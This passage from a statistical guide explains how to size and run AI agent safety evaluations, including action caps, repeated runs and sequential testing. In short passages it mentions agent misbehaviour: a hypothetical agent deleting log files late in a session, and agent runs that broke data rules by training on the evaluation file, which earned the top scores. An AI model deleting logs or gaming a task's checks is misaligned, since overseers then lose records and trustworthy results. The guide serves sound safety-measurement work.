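The developer runs each of 12 scenarios once per version, using the full limit of 300 actions and a separate token cap, and logs why each episode ended. The results below are invented.

| | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in an unsafe event | 11 | 8 |
| Reached the action cap | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped by the token cap | 0 | 3 |
| Actions observed | 1,100 | 1,500 |
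| Unsafe events per action | 0.010 | 0.0053 |

The 95% confidence interval for the unchanged hazard runs from about 0.0055 to 0.018. Five of the 11 events came in the first 50 actions of an episode, a rate of 0.011 per action, and six came later, a rate of 0.009. These similar rates show no sign that the hazard rises or falls during an episode, although 11 events are weak evidence.

The pilot's hazard ratio is 0.53, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.33. That interval is far too wide to plan with, so the developer keeps the chosen value of 0.5. Someone who planned from a pilot ratio that happened to be low would run too few episodes.

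The token cap stopped a quarter of the changed version's episodes and none of the unchanged version's. Keeping that cap in the main evaluation would leave the two versions with different lengths of follow-up, so the developer raises it until nearly every episode can reach action 300. The developer leaves the pilot out of the final analysis because it ran under the old cap.

Because the pilot ran to the full limit, evaluators can use its logs to work out what the results would have been under any shorter limit, provided that the agent didn't know its limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, compares budgets this way, by applying lower ones to completed runs. The comparison is paired because each run serves as its own control.

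### What each cap costs

The next table compares four caps for the main evaluation. Relative information is measured against runs of 300 actions, which count as the complete data. The number of episodes comes from Schoenfeld's formula with 80% power. The last three columns give the expected total cost under different price assumptions, measured in units of one ordinary action.

| Cap | Relative information | Episodes | Cost if starts are free | Cost if a start costs 20 actions | The same, if later actions cost more |
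|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 actions | 20% | 386 | 8,800 | 16,500 | 17,600 |
| 50 actions | 36% | 213 | 8,900 | 13,200 | 15,300 |
| 100 actions | 59% | 128 | 9,100 | 11,600 | 15,600 |
| 300 actions | 100% | 76 | 9,500 | 11,000 | 20,800 |

If starting an episode uses no extra resources, the cap hardly affects the total number of actions needed. An unsafe event occurs once per 100 actions on average in the unchanged version and once per 200 in the changed one, however the developer divides those actions into episodes. The small rise in the total comes from Schoenfeld's approximation. With Yang and colleagues' formula, the total is between 9,600 and 9,700 actions at all four caps.

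Starting a run usually takes compute, because the software has to set up an environment and the model has to read its instructions. If each start takes as much compute as 20 actions, a cap of 300 actions requires a third less compute than a cap of 25. Raising the cap above 300 saves almost nothing more.

Later actions can cost more than early ones because the model rereads the growing conversation before each one. The last column is based on a cost per action that rises steadily and has doubled by action 100. Under that assumption, the cheapest caps are between 50 and 100 actions. Caching the earlier text avoids much of the added cost. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compared coding agents and estimated that the same job cost $0.08 per run with one agent program and $1.86 with another on the same model, mostly because of differences in caching. The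 developer should therefore measure costs in the pilot instead of assuming a price per action.

Longer caps also make the plan less sensitive to a wrong guess about the hazard. Across the pilot's confidence interval for the unchanged hazard, a cap of 50 could require 136 to 352 episodes. A cap of 300 would require 68 to 95, because most episodes have an unsafe event before action 300 at either end of the interval. But short episodes can give results sooner if a developer has enough machines to run them all at once.

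### When the hazard falls or rises

Now suppose the hazard changes after action 50. In the falling case, it drops from 0.010 per action to 0.001. In the rising case, it increases from 0.001 to 0.010. In both cases, the safety change halves the hazard at every action, and starting an episode adds no overhead.

| Cap | Falling hazard: episodes | Falling hazard: actions | Rising hazard: episodes | Rising hazard: actions |
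|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 actions | 386 | 8,800 | 3,522 | 87,000 |
| 50 actions | 213 | 8,900 | 1,780 | 87,000 |
| 100 actions | 197 | 14,900 | 197 | 17,600 |
| 300 actions | 156 | 31,300 | 80 | 13,000 |

When the hazard falls during an episode, raising the cap from 50 to 300 actions more than triples the resources needed, because most of the extra actions come when unsafe events are rare. When the hazard rises, the short caps need almost seven times the resources of the longest one, because every new episode must first get through 50 low-risk actions. As a rule, extending the cap is worthwhile as long as the next actions would produce more unsafe events per unit of resources than the evaluation has averaged so far, counting the resources used to start episodes.

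This rule assumes that the hazard ratio is the same early and late in an episode. Some behaviour may appear only late. For example, an agent might begin deleting log files when its context window is nearly full, around action 200. With a cap of 100 actions, the developer would see no such deletions however many episodes it ran. Only long episodes can reveal this behaviour, and it takes many of them to show that it is rare. If 30 full-length episodes contain no deletions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of episodes with deletions is still 9.5%. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 full-length episodes without a deletion.

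### What longer limits gained in practice

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from several countries tested the effect of a longer limit. In one part of the exercise, the institutes gave two open models, called E and F, hacking challenges from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). Each model normally attempted every task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the institutes also ran attempts with a limit of 5 million.

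Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes for Model E, even though it had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. The researchers also calculated how many runs would have succeeded under lower limits, by counting only those that had succeeded within that many tokens. On both benchmarks, the gains from a higher limit levelled off before 1 million tokens.

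The transcripts suggest why. In 55% of its samples, Model E at some point repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. Model F usually gave up long before the limit, and hit it in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. An agent that keeps repeating itself has a hazard of solving the task close to zero, so extending its truncated runs would add almost no solutions. The share of truncated episodes is therefore a poor measure of what a longer limit would add.

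The result is specific to those two models, and the test with 5 million tokens on Cybench covered only Model E. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from longer limits, based on tests of up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with limits between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run. Performance kept rising well past the usual limits in hacking, difficult mathematics and command-line work, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. Unlike the joint exercise, this study replaced old parts of the conversation with summaries and let the models submit repeated answers, in some conditions with feedback on whether an answer was correct.

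According to UK AISI, models solved about 8% of the tasks in its own hacking challenges only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that within about 50 tool calls, most models had solved nearly all the Cybench tasks they would ever solve, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new ones after 800. If the unsafe event requires a skill like this, such as breaking into a protected system, a short limit can make a capable agent look harmless.

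Time limits can matter as much as token limits. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agents succeeded in 39.7% of runs with the benchmark's original time limits and 49.2% with a two-hour limit.

A longer limit cannot help an agent that stops too early on its own. In the study by Sonthalia and colleagues, one agent missed a warning that it was seeing only part of a file and concluded that a job with millions of records had only 49. It declared the task finished with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left.

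McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Using several shorter runs helped most on questions that the model answers without tools, and least on tasks in an environment that keeps the model's earlier changes. Agents in safety evaluations mostly work in environments that keep their changes, which is a reason to include long runs even when many short ones would use the same number of tokens.

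### Repeated runs of the same scenario

All the sample sizes so far are for independent episodes. If some scenarios are riskier than others, two runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, so the second adds less information than a run of a new scenario.

Suppose each scenario has m runs, and the outcomes of any two of them have a given correlation. The variance of the sum of these m outcomes consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Compared with m independent runs, the variance of the average is therefore larger by a factor called the design effect:

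design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 370 episodes are worth only 100 independent ones.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between runs of the same question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 runs per question. The correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. For ten runs per question, this gives design effects between 3.7 and 8.0. These values are for correct answers, and unsafe actions may be more or less consistent across runs. The study also counted runs that exceeded two minutes as wrong, which could raise the correlation if slow questions time out in every run.

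Mustahsan and colleagues call a high correlation a sign of good reliability, because the agent then behaves consistently. It also means that repeated runs of a task add little information. Under their variance formula, an average over all tasks is most precise when a fixed total number of runs is spread over as many different tasks as possible, with few repeats of each.

The design effect is much smaller if both versions run on the same scenarios and the analysis pairs them, as Miller recommends. Miller's sample-size formula for this comparison is:

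n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of scenarios, δ is the difference to detect, K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per scenario with each version, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs of the same scenario. The key term, ω², is the variance across scenarios of the true difference between the versions. It is small when the same scenarios are risky for both.

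The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which 39% of the unchanged version's episodes and 22% of the changed version's are unsafe within 50 actions. Two runs of the same scenario with the same version have a correlation of 0.3. The last two columns differ in how closely the scenarios' true risks agree between the versions.

| Runs per scenario and version | Episodes per version, different scenarios | Same scenarios, risks correlate at 0.5 | Same scenarios, risks correlate at 0.9 |
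|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 93 | 80 |
| 2 | 142 | 110 | 84 |
| 10 | 410 | 250 | 120 |

With ten runs per scenario, pairing cuts the requirement from 410 episodes to 120 if the two versions' risks agree closely, which is likely when the versions differ only in their instructions. However, 120 episodes would cover only 12 scenarios, and the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few. A t-test accounts for this and would need about two more scenarios. When the analysis uses event times, stratifying the Cox model by scenario serves the same purpose as pairing.

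Running each scenario several times in a pilot can show how many repeats are worthwhile. Once σ²/K is much smaller than ω², more repeats add almost no precision. This may explain why Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task but hardly fell between five and ten. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a guide to auditing which brands language models recommend, proposes running each prompt four times the ratio of the variance within prompts to the variance between them. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, that is about ten runs. But this rule is for telling individual prompts apart reliably. A developer who wants the average effect of a safety change can use fewer repeats and more scenarios.

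### How many runs recent studies needed

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. They ran each configuration ten times on the full benchmark. The score of a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation.

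The typical standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents with 80% power takes nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each pass covers all 500 tasks, so the totals are 4,500 and 18,000 episodes per agent.

These numbers apply only to differences on those 500 tasks. If the developer wants to know about similar tasks in general, ω² matters again. For example, if one agent's advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, no number of repeats on 500 tasks would be enough to detect an average advantage below about 1.25 points with 80% power.

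Zeng and colleagues studied methods that agents use to improve their own prompts, notes or software. In nine papers, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Confirming a true difference of that size would take about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark, 10 on questions about office documents, 19 on simulated household tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Confirming a true difference of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of the published margins, would take 181 runs per method on Terminal-Bench. Only 6 of the 171 published results were averages over more than one run of the improvement method.

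A run in this study means applying the whole method from the start and testing the result, so the variance between runs comes from both test noise and differences between the agents that the method produces. A developer who tests one fixed set of instructions has to account only for test noise, but someone who claims that a *training method* makes agents safer has to account for both. They must train several agents, because even thousands of episodes with one trained agent cannot show how the next one would turn out.

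Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Detecting the quality differences they saw between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent. In 10 of the 312 runs, the delivered program broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the evaluation file, which is closer to a safety failure than low quality is. These 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. Detecting a change that halves this rate of rule-breaking would take about 3,000 runs in total by Yang and colleagues' formula, so a sample large enough to rank agents by quality can be far too small to compare their safety.

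### Simulation and the final number

For the server agent, the developer chooses a cap of 300 actions and two runs of each version per scenario, and analyses the results with a Cox model stratified by scenario. The 76 episodes from the cost table are now too few, because stratifying with only four episodes per scenario loses some of the events. Allowing for this loss, the developer needs 29 scenarios, or 116 episodes, which use about 16,800 actions including starts.

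A cap of 100 would lose less information in this way. It would need 40 scenarios and 160 episodes, but would use only about 14,600 actions. The longer cap is still the better choice, because with 15% more actions the developer can observe the agent over a whole session and doesn't have to assume that the hazard ratio stays the same after action 100.

This calculation gives every scenario the same hazard. To drop that assumption, and to include completions or token caps, the developer can simulate the evaluation:

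```
repeat 2,000 times:
    for each of the 29 scenarios:
        draw the scenario's baseline hazard
        for each version, twice:
            draw the action of the unsafe event
                (hazard x 0.5 for the changed version)
            draw the action at which a token cap or
                completion would end the episode
            keep whichever comes first, up to action 300
    fit the Cox model, stratified by scenario
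    record whether P is below 0.05
power = share of the 2,000 evaluations with P below 0.05
```

With 2,000 repetitions, the estimated power is accurate to within about two percentage points. The developer should also run the program with a hazard ratio of 1 to check that it finds an effect in only about 5% of evaluations.

The number of episodes needed can depend heavily on the assumed baseline hazards. Suppose half of the scenarios have a hazard of 0.018 and half have 0.002, which still averages 0.010. The 116 episodes then give only about 70% power, because the low-hazard scenarios produce few events. The developer would need 38 scenarios, or 152 episodes. Because 12 pilot scenarios are too few to rule out such differences, 152 episodes is the safer choice.

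Simulation also works for verdicts and scores. For these outcomes, the usual analysis of repeated runs is a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that treats the scenarios as a random sample and gives each its own level of risk. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-3, advocates these models. According to Żatuchin, it also recommends pairing them with simulation-based power analysis. NIST's summary, *New Report*, covers the models but not power analysis. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has wider intervals. A planner has to choose between the two before writing the simulation, because only the second requires drawing new scenarios in every repetition.

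*A tutorial on tailored simulation-based sample-size planning for experimental designs* (Pargent, Koch and colleagues, 2024) gives code for planning with mixed models and shows how to plan for precision instead of power. For the server agent with equal hazards, 116 episodes would give adequate power, but the 95% confidence interval around an estimated ratio of 0.5 would run from about 0.31 to 0.81. That interval is too wide if a developer needs to know whether the change prevents a third or two thirds of unsafe events.

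Simulated data should never end up in the same files as real logs. Żatuchin had to withdraw the run counts recommended in the first version of the guide because the analysis program that produced them had replaced the study's data with synthetic data.

### Looking at the results before the end

A developer may want to check the results partway through and stop if the change clearly works. But testing at the usual 5% threshold each time would produce too many false positives. A change that does nothing would appear significant in about 8% of evaluations with two equally spaced checks, and in about 14% with five.

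Group-sequential designs solve this by setting a stricter threshold for early looks. With one look halfway through, the widely used O'Brien-Fleming rule requires a result at least 2.80 standard errors from zero at that look and at least 1.98 at the end. This keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% and increases the required number of events by less than 1%. If the safety change halves the hazard, the evaluation has about a one-in-five chance of stopping halfway.

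The first look should come after half of the planned unsafe events, rather than after half of the episodes. In the plan with 116 episodes, the developer expects about 100 events, so the first look should come after 50. If the true hazards were half as high as assumed, 58 episodes would produce only about 38 events, and a look then would use a threshold meant for 50.

Running the scenarios in batches means that each look includes complete episodes. If all 116 episodes start together, half of the expected events will have happened by about action 78, before any episode reaches the cap. The first look would then cover only early behaviour, and the developer could stop because of an effect that later wears off. The developer should treat any episodes still running at a look as censored at their latest action, not leave them out.

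The developer also has to count every version tested. Zeng and colleagues studied agents that repeatedly revised their instructions or skills and kept whichever revision scored higher on a small, noisy test. The recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers tested the same revisions again with more runs, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. A developer who tries ten safety changes and keeps the one with the fewest unsafe events should test that change again on new episodes, with a sample size planned for that final comparison.
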